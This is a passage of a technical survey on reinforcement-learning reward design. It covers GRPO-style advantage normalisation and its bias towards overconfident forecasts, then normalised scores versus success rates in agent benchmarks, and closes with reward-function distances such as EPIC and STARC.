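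This correction scales all the advantages in a group by the same factor, so their order and relative spacing stay the same. A large reward still dominates the comparison between two answers. The correction does change how much the group counts relative to other groups and the KL penalty.

Unlike GRPO, the formula is not invariant to scale. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change their correlations, so the divisor stays the same and every advantage is also multiplied by ten. With a single reward, the divisor is 1 and CorrGRPO only subtracts the mean. In the example of the 12 right answers, a penalty of 0.001 would then give an advantage of about −0.0009 instead of −3.3.

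The opposite risk is that the advantages could become enormous. If two rewards of different sizes always move in opposite directions, their correlations add up to zero, which leaves only ε in the divisor. This could happen in a small group where every right answer is long and every wrong answer is short.

Hu and colleagues report that their method outperformed GRPO on most of their tests. Their largest programming model solved 24.1% of problems from LeetCode, compared with 15.8% for GRPO and 16.2% for GDPO. On a test of whether agents complete tasks while resisting malicious instructions, a small model's combined score rose from 60.1% to 89.6%, although the largest model scored slightly lower than with GRPO.

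These comparisons also changed the typical size of the advantages. In the programming task, passing all tests earned 0.6. If half the programs in a group pass and the other rewards are equal, GRPO gives advantages of 1 and −1, while CorrGRPO gives 0.3 and −0.3. Smaller advantages make any KL penalty relatively stronger, which may explain part of the improvement. Hu and colleagues did find that their models' answers often stayed more random during training. Repeating the comparison with the same average advantage size for both methods would show how much the correlations contribute.

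### How normalising produces overconfident forecasts

Dividing by σ can also change which answer is best when outcomes are random. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of an event. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model had given to what happened. Like the squared deduction in Damani and colleagues' method, this reward normally favours honest forecasts.

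Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and half the answers in a group predict 70% while the other half predict 80%. If the event happens, the 80% forecast earns 0.134 more. If it doesn't, the 80% forecast earns 0.405 less. On average, the higher forecast is worse:

0.7 × 0.134 − 0.3 × 0.405 ≈ −0.028

GRPO normalises these rewards after the outcome is known, and every answer in the group is scored against that same outcome. The better forecast gets an advantage of 1 and the worse one gets −1. The 80% forecast therefore has an average advantage of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and the honest one has −0.4. This happens because normalising gives the 80% forecast's rare, large losses the same weight as its frequent, small gains.

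The same argument applies to predicting 90% rather than 80%, and to still higher predictions. In a simulation with 20 kinds of event, the models trained with GRPO ended up predicting 99% for every event with a true probability above one half, and 1% for every event below it. The average gap between predicted and actual frequencies was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division by σ.

Bereket and Leskovec found the same pattern when they trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to predict the results of genetic experiments. The gap was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Accuracy did not reveal the problem, because it depends only on whether a forecast is above or below 50%. It was 67% with the division and 68% without it.

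Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, extended the analysis to events with more than two outcomes. In large groups, the division by σ makes the model aim for probabilities proportional to

q(k)/(σ(k) + ε)

where q(k) is the true probability of outcome k, and σ(k) is the standard deviation of the group's rewards if k happens. Outcomes with widely spread rewards get too little weight. For a yes-or-no event with the logarithmic reward, the odds that the model aims for are roughly the true odds times the odds it currently predicts. A model that correctly predicts 70% would therefore aim for about 84%, and then for 93%.

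With several outcomes or other scoring rules, the distortion could also flatten the forecast or shift probability between outcomes. Ye and colleagues trained a model with 106 billion parameters to search the news and forecast events. Under two scoring rules, dividing by σ made the model's forecasts too extreme and significantly worsened their scores, but did not significantly change how often the outcome it rated most likely was correct.

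### The case for keeping the division

The simplest remedy is to subtract the mean and leave out the division, as Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), a 2025 variant, does. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, explain what this changes when answers are simply right or wrong. If the model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, then σ is about √(p(1 − p)) in a large group. Without the division, training raises the average of p over all prompts. With it, training raises the average of

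2 arcsin √p

This function is steepest when p is close to 0 or 1. Improving one prompt from 95% to 97% counts about as much as improving another from 50% to 55%. Answering every prompt correctly is still the best outcome, but the two objectives can rank other outcomes differently when improving on one prompt makes the model worse on another.

The extra weight on extreme cases can help a model with hard problems. Bay and Yearick simulated training on 6,000 prompts, with difficulties taken from a large collection of mathematics problems. On the hardest quarter, the success rate reached 99% with the division and 88% without it. The simulation gave each prompt its own parameter, so progress on one could not harm another. For right-or-wrong rewards, the division at least doubles the size of every update, so part of the difference may come from faster learning overall.

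Liu and colleagues found a more striking benefit of dividing by σ with a real language model. When they removed the division from GRPO in the tool-use task, the model never produced the required format, although its accuracy was close to that of ordinary GRPO. They attribute the failure to unstable training. The reward scales may also explain it, because the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, while the format reward was only 0 or 1. When answers in a group differ only in format, dividing by σ enlarges the difference in their rewards, so the same effect that exaggerates a trivial length penalty may have helped the model learn a useful format.

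Normalising also lets developers change the units of a reward without adjusting the learning rate or the KL penalty. It limits each advantage in a group of G answers to √(G − 1) in size, so one extreme reward cannot cause an unlimited update.

Dividing by a single number for the whole batch, as Lin and colleagues do, keeps some of these benefits. The overall units still cancel, but a penalty of 0.001 in one group stays small beside a wrong answer in another. A single random event also has little influence on the scale, which should largely prevent the bias towards extreme forecasts. However, *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* reports that scaling each group separately improved results for its smaller model. Late in training, when almost every answer is right, small penalties may be the main differences left in a batch, so a batch-wide scale would enlarge them too.

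## Should agents be compared by normalised reward or by success rate?

Researchers also normalise rewards after training, when they compare finished agents. They choose a low return m and a high return M as endpoints, and convert an agent's average return G into

z = (G − m)/(M − m)

This is *min–max normalisation*. A return of m becomes 0, a return of M becomes 1, and returns outside the range fall below 0 or above 1. Suppose the designer of the delivery robot sets m to −108, the return for a crash, and M to 80, the return for a quick arrival. The short route, worth 70.6 on average, then scores 0.95, and the long route, worth 65, scores 0.92. The short route still scores higher, although the long route has the higher success rate.

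A success rate of 80% means the same thing in every task and under every reward function, and nobody has to choose endpoints or decide how bad a crash is. But it doesn't show how long the agent took, how close it came when it failed, or what kind of failure it was.

### What a success rate leaves out

MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds in which agents find keys, open doors and walk to a goal, has a reward that depends on time. An agent that reaches the goal earns

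1 − 0.9 × steps/limit

and an agent that fails earns 0. *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* (2022) works through an example in a room with a locked door, where the limit is 640 steps. A direct path of 18 steps earns 0.9747, and a detour of 28 steps earns 0.9606. Two agents that always took these paths would both have a success rate of 100%, and only the reward would separate them.

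The reward also determines how much speed counts relative to reliability. An agent that always succeeds but takes 320 steps earns 0.55, so it ranks below one that takes 18 steps but succeeds only 60% of the time, which averages 0.585. If MiniGrid's designers had set the step penalty coefficient to 0.5 instead of 0.9, the averages would be 0.75 and 0.59, and the reliable agent would rank higher. A researcher who considers a 40% failure rate unacceptable should therefore look at the success rate too.

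Partial progress matters most when an agent rarely succeeds. Ferraro, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2024), in *Representing Positional Information in Generative World Models for Object Manipulation*, trained simulated robot arms to move objects to a target. An attempt counted as a success if the object was within 5 cm of the target at the end. A cube that starts 30 cm away and ends 6 cm away is a failure by this standard, exactly like a cube that the robot never touched. For their main results, the researchers used a score that gives credit for getting closer:

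score = exp(−d/D)

Here d is the remaining distance, and D is the target's distance from the origin, which is roughly where the object starts. The cube that ends 6 cm away scores 0.82.

Under this score, an object that stays where it started gets exp(−1), or about 0.37, instead of 0. Two existing systems averaged 0.32 and 0.29 over four tasks, no better than they would have scored by leaving the object alone if every object had started at the origin. Versions that gave the policy more direct information about the target's position averaged between 0.60 and 0.70.

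The exponential also means that the score can separate robots that min–max normalisation would score equally. Suppose one robot always covers half the distance to the target, while another reaches the target exactly in half of its attempts and doesn't move in the rest. The average remaining distance is the same for both, so min–max normalisation would give them the same score. The exponential score gives the first robot 0.61 and the second 0.68.

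Success rates also depend on hand-set constants. If Ferraro and colleagues had set the threshold at 10 cm, the cube that ended 6 cm away would have counted as a success. A longer time limit can turn a slow failure into a success without any change in the agent.

Some rewards discard the same information as a success rate. *Avoidance Learning Using Observational Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes MiniGrid environments with lava, where an agent earns 0 whether it walks into the lava or runs out of time. Neither its average reward nor its success rate distinguishes these two failures. In *RigLSTM* (2023), the reward is 1 for completing a MiniGrid task within the time limit and 0 otherwise, so the average reward equals the success rate.

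### Two agents and a crash penalty

Suppose agent A succeeds in 80% of episodes and crashes in 20%, while agent B succeeds in 70% and runs out of time in 30%. The reward is 100 for success and 0 for running out of time, with no step rewards. If the crash reward is −100, A's average return is 80 − 20 = 60 and B's is 70. Normalising these returns with −100 and 100 as the endpoints gives scores of 160/200 = 0.80 for A and 170/200 = 0.85 for B.

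B wins, but only because of the crash penalty:

| Crash reward | A's return | B's return | A normalised | B normalised | Time-out normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 60 | 70 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| −50 | 70 | 70 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| −10 | 78 | 70 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 80 | 70 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0 |

With a crash reward of −10, A wins. The order flips at −50, where the two agents are equal.

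One might expect normalisation to remove the designer's choice of penalty, since a crash always becomes 0 and a success always becomes 1. The penalty survives as the position of the middle outcome. If a crash costs P, running out of time becomes

θ = P/(100 + P)

which is also the indifference point between a risky attempt and a certain time-out. A's score is always 0.80, because all its episodes end at one of the endpoints. B's score is 0.70 + 0.30θ, so B wins whenever θ is above one third.

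The last row of the table gives the success rates, so success rate is the special case in which running out of time is as bad as crashing. That may be reasonable in a video game where the player loses a life either way. It is a strong assumption for a robot that moves among people, and a researcher who reports only success rates makes it implicitly.

The table also shows why normalised scores from different papers may not be comparable. B behaves identically in every row, but its score ranges from 0.70 to 0.85. If one laboratory tests A with a crash reward of −10 and another tests B with −100, a reader who sees 0.80 for A and 0.85 for B will conclude that B is better. Under the first laboratory's rewards, A would have scored higher than B.

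### Averaging over several tasks

Researchers often test agents on many tasks and want a single number at the end. Suppose returns on the first task can range from 0 to 1,000, and returns on the second from 0 to 10:

| Agent | First task | Second task | Average return | Average normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 600 | 2 | 301 | 0.40 |
| D | 500 | 8 | 254 | 0.65 |

C has the higher average return because it leads by 100 points on the first task, while D leads by only 6 of the 10 points available on the second. The task with the larger range decides the comparison, and D would have had the lower average even if it had scored all 10 points. After normalisation, C leads by 0.1 on the first task and D leads by 0.6 on the second, so the order reverses.

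Normalisation can reverse this order because it divides the returns on the two tasks by different numbers. On either task alone, the order of C and D stays the same. For N tasks, the gap between two agents' average normalised scores is

(1/N) × the sum of (G₁ − G₂)/(M − m) over the tasks

where G₁ and G₂ are the two agents' returns on a task. The lower endpoint has cancelled out of the numerator, so only the width of each range affects which agent has the higher average. Halving the width of a task's range doubles that task's weight.

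Giving each task's full reward range equal weight is also a choice. If the first task were driving through a city and the second were parking, few people would want the two ranges to count equally. Averaging success rates raises the same issue, because a percentage point counts equally in every task.

### Choosing the endpoints

The range above was the set of theoretically possible returns, but for many tasks nobody knows the highest possible return, or no agent comes anywhere near it. Researchers therefore often use the scores of random play and of a human. Others use the worst and best agents in the comparison. Here are C and D again with different endpoints:

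| Endpoints | First range | Second range | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical bounds | 0 to 1,000 | 0 to 10 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Random and human play | 400 to 550 | 0 to 10 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Worst and best of C and D | 500 to 600 | 2 to 8 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The same, with agent E added | 0 to 600 | 2 to 8 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| The same, with agent F added instead | 500 to 600 | 2 to 10 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

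In the second row, random play earns 400 on the first task and a human earns 550. This range is narrow, so C's lead of 100 points now outweighs D's lead on the second task. In the last two rows, the scores of C and D stay the same, but their order depends on which agent is added. Agent E earns 0 and 5 on the two tasks, which widens the first range and shrinks C's normalised lead there. Agent F earns 550 and 10, which widens the second range and shrinks D's normalised lead.

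These problems date back to the standard benchmark for Atari games. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) tested five versions of a learning agent on 55 games, where the versions differed in how they encoded the screen or the console's memory. The paper normalised the scores in several ways and described the faults of each.

The simplest method divided each score by the absolute value of a random player's score. In Freeway, a random player scores close to 0, so agents that scored between 10 and 20 points had normalised scores in the thousands. In Asteroids, no learning agent got above 1. This method also depends on the game's zero point, because adding 100 points to every score would change the ratios.

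A second method took the lowest and highest scores of 37 simple players, which pressed buttons at random, always performed the same action, or mostly performed the same action. A third used the lowest and highest scores of the five learning agents. In the game Zaxxon, the version called LSH scored 3,365 points and the version called BASS scored 2,069. Their normalised scores vary enormously with the endpoints:

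| Endpoints in Zaxxon | Range | LSH | BASS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple players | 0 to 2 | about 1,680 | about 1,030 |
| Random play and a human beginner | 0 to 820 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| The five learning agents | 70 to 3,365 | 1 | 0.61 |

When the simple players' scores are the endpoints for normalisation, Zaxxon alone gives LSH a lead of about 650 over BASS. To match LSH's average, BASS would have to lead by about 12 on each of the other 54 games, or 12 times the full range of the simple players' scores. LSH looked far better than the other versions on this average entirely because of Zaxxon, yet BASS was significantly better than LSH on 36 games and significantly worse on only 17.

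Bellemare and colleagues recommended looking at the median as well, since one extreme game barely affects it. They also plotted the share of games in which each agent reached a given score. Many researchers now use the *interquartile mean*, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. These measures all limit the influence of a badly chosen range, but also give less weight to a real breakthrough on a few difficult games.

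Using the learning agents' own lowest and highest scores as endpoints keeps every normalised score between 0 and 1, but the best agent always gets 1, however badly it plays. In the game Venture, BASS got 1 although no agent came close to a human's score.

A scale based on human scores depends on who played, even if it seems more meaningful. Bellemare and colleagues used a beginner who had never played Atari games, and averaged the scores over only five episodes per game. In Seaquest, the beginner scored 156 and random play scored 108. BASS scored 665, far below the 5,132 that a planning program scored in the same paper. Yet on a scale where random play is 0 and the beginner is 1, BASS would score 11.6, which would suggest superhuman play.

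In Boxing, the beginner scored −2 points, worse than random play's −1. If someone used these scores as the human and random endpoints, M − m would be negative, and better agents would get lower normalised scores. The best learning agent, with 44 points, would get −45, and the worst, with −3, would get 2. Bellemare and colleagues did not make this mistake, but someone applying such a formula automatically to dozens of games could. They also noted that people often play for reasons other than a high score and have prior knowledge that an agent lacks.

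Papers still use different endpoints to normalise returns. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel, 2026) trains an agent on many variations of its reward function and tests it on the original. It scores the return of random play as 0 and an "optimal" return as 1, and lists both returns for every task, so readers can convert the scores back to raw returns or substitute other endpoints.

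The "optimal" returns come from earlier work and are not upper limits. Lee and colleagues used the same procedure and got an average of 1.617 for SimbaV2 on the MuJoCo tasks, so "optimal" there seems to mean a good score from an older agent. That is a usable reference point, but a score of 1 doesn't mean the agent can't improve.

*Sparsity-Driven Plasticity in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Todorov, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues, 2025) divides each MiniGrid return by the highest achievable reward in that environment, so a return of 0 is the lower endpoint of the scale. This suits MiniGrid, where a failure earns 0. It would work badly on a task that Nauman and colleagues use, in which a humanoid robot reaches for a point. Random play returns −5,024 on that task and the "optimal" return is 12,000, so a random agent would score −0.42 instead of 0.

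In language-model training, researchers may normalise rewards using the lowest and highest rewards among the runs being compared. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) compares ways of dividing a fixed computing budget between generating answers, updating the model and grading. It uses five reward systems with incompatible scales. For each combination of reward system and budget, the run with the lowest reward gets 0 and the run with the highest gets 1. This preserves the order within each combination, but a score of 1 doesn't show how good the model is, and adding one very poor run would raise the scores of all the runs between the lowest and highest. The paper therefore also reports accuracy on a common scale.

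### Mixed reward versions in Meta-World

Success rate avoids all these difficulties with endpoints, but it cannot make a comparison fair if the agents were trained on different rewards. Meta-World is a set of 50 simulated robot-arm tasks, such as closing a door or picking up and placing an object. Researchers use it to test whether one agent can learn many tasks, and the standard measure is the average success rate.

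New reward functions replaced Meta-World's original ones at some point after the benchmark's release. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) calls the two versions V1 and V2. In the pick-and-place task, the V1 reward per time step starts slightly below 0 and rises to about 1,200, while the V2 reward starts at 0 and reaches 10 when the agent solves the task. Because the change was undocumented, researchers compared agents they had trained on one version with published results from the other.

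One such comparison involved three methods for sharing a neural network between tasks. Soft Modularization learns which parts of the network each task should use. PaCo combines shared parameters with separate ones for each task, and MOORE combines a set of shared representations that it keeps distinct from one another. The published figures come from a table in the 2024 paper by Hendawy, Peters and D'Eramo that introduced MOORE. McLean and colleagues ran all three methods again on both versions, with 10 training runs for each. Here are the success rates, in per cent, on MT10, a set of 10 tasks:

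| Method | Rewards behind published figure | Published | All on V1 | All on V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | V1 | 71.8 | 71.4 | 84.9 |
| PaCo | V2 | 85.4 | 26.2 | 73.6 |
| MOORE | V2 | 88.7 | 61.4 | 83.2 |

Soft Modularization came last of the three methods in the published comparison, but first when all three used the same version of the rewards, whichever version that was. It had trailed MOORE by 16.9 points in success rate, and using V2 rewards raised its success rate by 13.5 points.

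The different rewards explain only part of the reversal. A score of 84.9 would have put Soft Modularization slightly behind the published figures for PaCo and MOORE. It came first on V2 because those two methods scored lower in the new runs than in the published table. Its lead over MOORE on V2 is only 1.7 points, which is too small to establish which method is better. The safer conclusion is that the published table was not a good reason to rank Soft Modularization far below MOORE.

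The published order is also somewhat uncertain, because a second table by McLean and colleagues lists PaCo's published MT10 result as 71.6 instead of 85.4. If 71.6 is correct, Soft Modularization was narrowly second rather than last.

The results were much closer on all 50 tasks, where MOORE led Soft Modularization by 61.2% to 60.6% on V1 and trailed by 65.3% to 65.8% on V2. The published success rates had been 61.0% for Soft Modularization, 57.3% for PaCo and 72.9% for MOORE. But the second table gives MOORE's new result as 72.0%, which would put it clearly ahead, so the order on the larger set is unsettled.

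Success rates are probably lower on V1 because reward scales differ so much between tasks. When McLean and colleagues trained a simpler baseline agent on both versions, it had much smaller errors in its value estimates and a higher success rate on V2.

But V1 and V2 also differ in design. V1's designers wrote one reward function for picking up and placing an object, then adapted it to the other tasks by removing steps. For some tasks, maximising the adapted reward never produced a high success rate. V2's designers wrote 50 mostly separate functions so that PPO could learn each task, and it reached a success rate of roughly 90% on at least 45 tasks. An agent might therefore do better on V2 because the rewards describe the tasks better, even if the scale made no difference.

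In experiments with agents that have to adapt quickly to new tasks, MAML did about equally well on both versions, while RL² did much worse on V1. MAML fits its baseline directly to the returns instead of learning it gradually, which keeps the advantages small on either version. RL² receives the raw rewards as an input to its network. Both results fit an explanation based on reward scale, but overall success was modest, so the experiments could have missed a moderate effect of reward design. A direct test would divide each task's V1 rewards by a constant to match their range in V2, then retrain the agents. Any remaining gap would be due to the design.

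McLean and colleagues released a version of Meta-World that lets users select either set of rewards. They recommend that researchers state which version they used and run competing methods themselves instead of copying published numbers. In their tests, a fourth method, PCGrad, scored 70.5% on MT10 instead of the published 90%, probably because its developers used an early version of Meta-World that no longer exists.

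### When to report both

A success rate is enough if all successes are equally good and all failures equally bad. In most of the tasks discussed here, they are not, and reporting the average return as well gives the reader more than two separate scores. In MiniGrid, failures earn 0, so

average return = success rate × average reward of a success

Suppose a paper reports an average return of 0.585 and a success rate of 60% in the room with the locked door. Dividing the return by the success rate gives 0.975, so the successful episodes took about 18 steps on average. A reader could not distinguish this fast, unreliable agent from a slow one that always succeeds by the return alone. *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (Lillo and Cheney, 2026) reports both measures for agents that learn a sequence of MiniGrid tasks, using the success rate to show whether an agent solves a task and the reward to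 show how efficiently it does so.

When both measures favour the same agent, the result depends less on the reward constants. In *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation*, Ben-Iwhiwhu, Dick and colleagues (2021) gave a policy network extra units that can strengthen, weaken or switch off its other units. On Meta-World, this network beat a standard one on both return and success rate. They also stated which version of the rewards they used (V2), information that is missing from the mixed tables.

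When the measures disagree, the researcher has to decide which one reflects the agent's purpose. Wilhelm and Kao trained models with a grader that scores each step of a mathematical argument. Accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems was highest, at 71.4%, in the setting that spent the most computation on updates. A separate judge of reasoning quality scored a middle setting higher, by 0.761 to 0.746. The difference is small and there were few training runs, but a researcher could reasonably choose one model for correct answers and another for sound arguments.

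If agents can fail in several ways, the researcher should also report the reward constants. Suppose a success earns 100 and a crash earns −100. Agent A has a success rate of 80% and an average return of 60. Its successes contribute 80, so crashes must have lowered its return by 20, which means it crashed in 20% of its episodes. Agent B's successes account for its whole return of 70, so it never crashed. A reader who thinks the crash reward should be −60 can then calculate that A would score 68 and B would still score 70, without testing either agent again. With step rewards, the return also depends on how long the episodes last, so the researcher should publish the crash rate and the average duration directly.

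## How can two reward functions be compared without training an agent?

McLean and colleagues had to train many agents to find out how Meta-World's two sets of rewards differ in practice. This is the usual way to compare reward functions, but it is slow, and a poor result may come from the learning algorithm instead of the reward function. A good result can also mislead. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a learned reward function that ranks them A, C, B. An agent that maximises this function goes to A, as the user wants. If A becomes unreachable, however, the agent goes to C, the worst of the three. Comparing the functions directly would reveal the error before the agent acts on it.

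### Why subtraction misleads

The simplest comparison is to subtract one function's rewards from the other's. Suppose a robot can stay in its room or move to the other one at each step, and γ is 0.5. Here are four reward functions for it:

| Reward function | Stay in A | A to B | B to A | Stay in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain B | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Shaped B | −1 | 8 | −11 | −2 |
| Tiny B | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
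| Tiny A | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |

Plain B and Shaped B differ on all four possible steps, and the Euclidean distance between them is 13.2. Yet Shaped B is Plain B with potential-based shaping, using potentials of 2 in room A and 12 in room B, so both functions rank all policies the same way from any given starting room. Tiny B and Tiny A are 0.02 apart, but Tiny B makes it best to stay in room B and Tiny A makes it best to stay in room A.

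### How EPIC works

Gleave and colleagues' method, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), first removes any potential-based shaping. This step is called *canonicalisation*, because it turns all shaped versions of a function into one standard version:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γE[R(s′, A, S′)] − E[R(s, A, S′)] − γE[R(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters stand for randomly drawn states and actions. The formula subtracts the average reward for leaving s, adds γ times the average reward for leaving s′, and subtracts γ times the overall average. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. Apart from a constant, this lowers the average reward for leaving s by Φ(s) and the average for leaving s′ by Φ(s′), so the shaping terms cancel in the formula.

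Under Shaped B, the average reward is 3.5 for leaving room A, −6.5 for leaving room B and −1.5 overall, where "leaving" includes staying put. The move from A to B therefore becomes

8 + 0.5 × (−6.5) − 3.5 − 0.5 × (−1.5) = 2

The four canonical rewards are −2, 2, −2 and 2, exactly the same as for Plain B.

EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two functions' canonical rewards and converts it into a distance:

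D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

A correlation ignores overall size, so Tiny B is at distance 0 from Plain B. Tiny A is at distance 1, the maximum, from both. A function that gives 4 for every change of room has a correlation of 0 with Plain B, which makes the distance about 0.71. A distance near 0.7 therefore means two functions are roughly uncorrelated.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) shows that EPIC's distance can also be computed in three steps: canonicalise each reward function, divide it by a *norm* (a measure of its overall size), and take half the distance between the results.

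### What EPIC guarantees

*Regret* is the return that an agent loses by optimising the wrong function. Let π₁ and π₂ be the best policies for R₁ and R₂, and let J₁ be the expected return under R₁. Gleave and colleagues prove that

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ 16K‖R₁‖D/(1 − γ)

where ‖R₁‖ is a norm of R₁. The researcher also has to choose a *coverage distribution*, which determines how much each transition counts in the correlation. K is large if either best policy often makes transitions that this distribution rarely includes.

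The bound holds for any environment dynamics, but it is loose. If every reward is 1 or −1, no policy can lose more than 2/(1 − γ) anyway, so the bound is informative only when D is below 1/(8K), which is at most 1/8 because K is at least 1.

Gleave and colleagues tested the distance in a maze where a moving point has to get around a wall. They learned four reward functions from data based on the true reward, and designed a fifth, Mirage, to fool the method. They measured distances over random moves and over a mixture of random and expert moves, then trained agents on each function and scored them by the true reward:

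| Reward function | Distance, random moves | Distance, mixed moves | Return | Return with wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
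| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the four learned functions, a small distance went with a good return, even after the researchers moved the wall. Mirage equals the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. Random moves rarely reach that spot, so judged by distance, Mirage looked like the best of the five. The theorem still holds, because an agent that optimises Mirage seeks out transitions that are rare in the random sample, which makes K very large.

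### Where the guarantee falls short

Skalse and colleagues object that EPIC's bound compares regret with the size of the rewards instead of the range of returns that the agent can influence. For example, suppose a robot ends every step in room A or room B with equal probability, whatever it does. Two reward functions both give 100 for ending in A and −100 for ending in B, but one also gives 1 for turning left, while the other also gives 1 for turning right.

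The robot cannot affect the large rewards, so only the direction of its turns matters, and the two functions reward opposite behaviour. But the EPIC distance is only 0.005, because the large rewards dominate the correlation. Even with K = 1, the bound on regret is about 8/(1 − γ), which is true but useless here because the robot can lose at most 1/(1 − γ). Skalse and colleagues prove that such pairs exist in every environment, with distances as close to zero as you like.

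EPIC can assign a distance above zero to two equivalent reward functions. For example, suppose both functions reward only one action in one state. The first gives 1 if the robot stays where it is and 0.1 if it moves to a particular neighbouring state, and the second swaps these values. Under either function, a policy does better the more often it takes that action in that state, so the two functions rank all policies alike in every environment.

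### How STARC differs

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances with the same three steps as EPIC. Its canonicalisation removes shaping and also any change that moves reward between an action's possible next states without altering the action's average reward. One way to do this, called VAL, is

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s)

Here S′ is drawn from the states that action a can lead to, and V is the value of each state under some fixed policy, such as acting at random. In the two-room example, the ±100 averages out. One function becomes 0.5 for left and −0.5 for right, and the other becomes the reverse, so the distance between them is as large as possible.

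Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance d is zero exactly when the two functions rank all policies alike. For any two policies π₁ and π₂ where R₂ ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁,

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d

There is also a proven lower bound of the same form. Some pair of policies loses at least L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d, where the bracket is the full range of returns available under R₁. A small distance d is therefore sufficient and necessary for a low worst-case regret.

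In the geometric picture used for hackable proxies, a STARC distance is small when the angle between the directions of the two reward functions is small. The constants U and L depend on the environment and on the version of STARC, so a distance of 0.2 does not correspond to a fixed amount of regret.

EPIC has the advantage of not depending on the environment's dynamics. Gleave and colleagues compare two reward functions for a small grid, one of which includes a cliff with a penalty of 4. Both have the same best policy if the agent never slips, but if it might slip, the cliff penalty makes a detour worthwhile. The EPIC distance between the two functions is 0.27 in either case. A STARC distance applies to only one environment, so the researcher would have to recalculate it for the slippery grid.

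### How much the choice of norm matters

Skalse and colleagues tested over 200 combinations of canonicalisation, norm and distance. They generated 192 random environments, each with 32 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95. In each environment, they drew 16 pairs of random reward functions. Two random functions are nearly always far apart, so they moved from one to the other in 16 steps, which gave 49,152 comparisons in total. For each comparison, they found the best policy under each function, calculated how much return that policy lost under the other function as a share of the range of returns, and averaged the two losses.

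The table shows how strongly some of the distances correlated with this regret. The L1 norm adds up absolute values, L2 is the square root of the sum of squares, and L∞ is the largest absolute value. Weighted norms weight each transition by its probability.

| Norm to divide by | Norm for distance | No canonicalisation | EPIC's | VAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | L2 | 0.304 | 0.122 | 0.146 |
| L1 | L1 | 0.597 | 0.814 | 0.873 |
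| L2 | L2 | 0.618 | 0.778 | 0.856 |
| L∞ | L∞ | 0.555 | 0.554 | 0.756 |
| Weighted L2 | Weighted L2 | 0.615 | 0.823 | 0.856 |
| Weighted L∞ | L∞ | −0.046 | 0.052 | 0.816 |

Simply subtracting one reward function from the other gave a distance that had a correlation of 0.304 with regret. Dividing by the L2 norm doubled the correlation, while canonicalising without dividing lowered it. The standard version of EPIC, which uses the L2 norm twice, reached a correlation of 0.778.

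A mismatch can give very poor results, as the last row shows. The weighted norm ignores transitions that cannot happen, but the unweighted distance includes them, so their arbitrary rewards probably dominate the distance. VAL avoids this because it has already averaged over the next states that can occur. VAL's correlation stayed between 0.71 and 0.87 whichever norm the researchers divided by, while the correlation for EPIC's canonicalisation ranged from 0.05 to 0.83.

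The highest correlation, 0.876, came from a variant of VAL that removes only shaping, so it isn't a STARC distance. The margin is tiny, and Skalse and colleagues describe their experiments as indicative rather than conclusive about which version is best. Random environments may also differ systematically from real tasks.

### Estimating a distance from samples

In large environments, researchers have to estimate these distances from samples. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped version of it, although the correct value is 0. They estimated 1.71 for the exact opposite of the true reward, where the correct value is 2. The estimates were in the right order, but their values were not usable. Both errors are consistent with independent noise, which would pull every estimate towards 1.41, the value for unrelated functions.

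EPIC has a related weakness, because its averages include transitions that may be missing from the data or physically impossible. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward function may be inaccurate on such transitions because they were not in its training data. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) measured the effect of missing data by applying 1,000 random shapings to a reward function with eight states and canonicalising the same transition each time. With complete data, every shaping gave the same result. The standard deviation of the results was 2.84 with a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with 77% missing, although the unshaped reward was 1.

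Nyanhongo and colleagues propose a canonicalisation that handles missing transitions better. They reject STARC's canonicalisation for large tasks because estimating V takes repeated computation, which a direct comparison is supposed to avoid. The objection is partly fair, but V is the value function of one fixed policy, so estimating it is still easier than finding a good policy.

### Recent uses and a negative result

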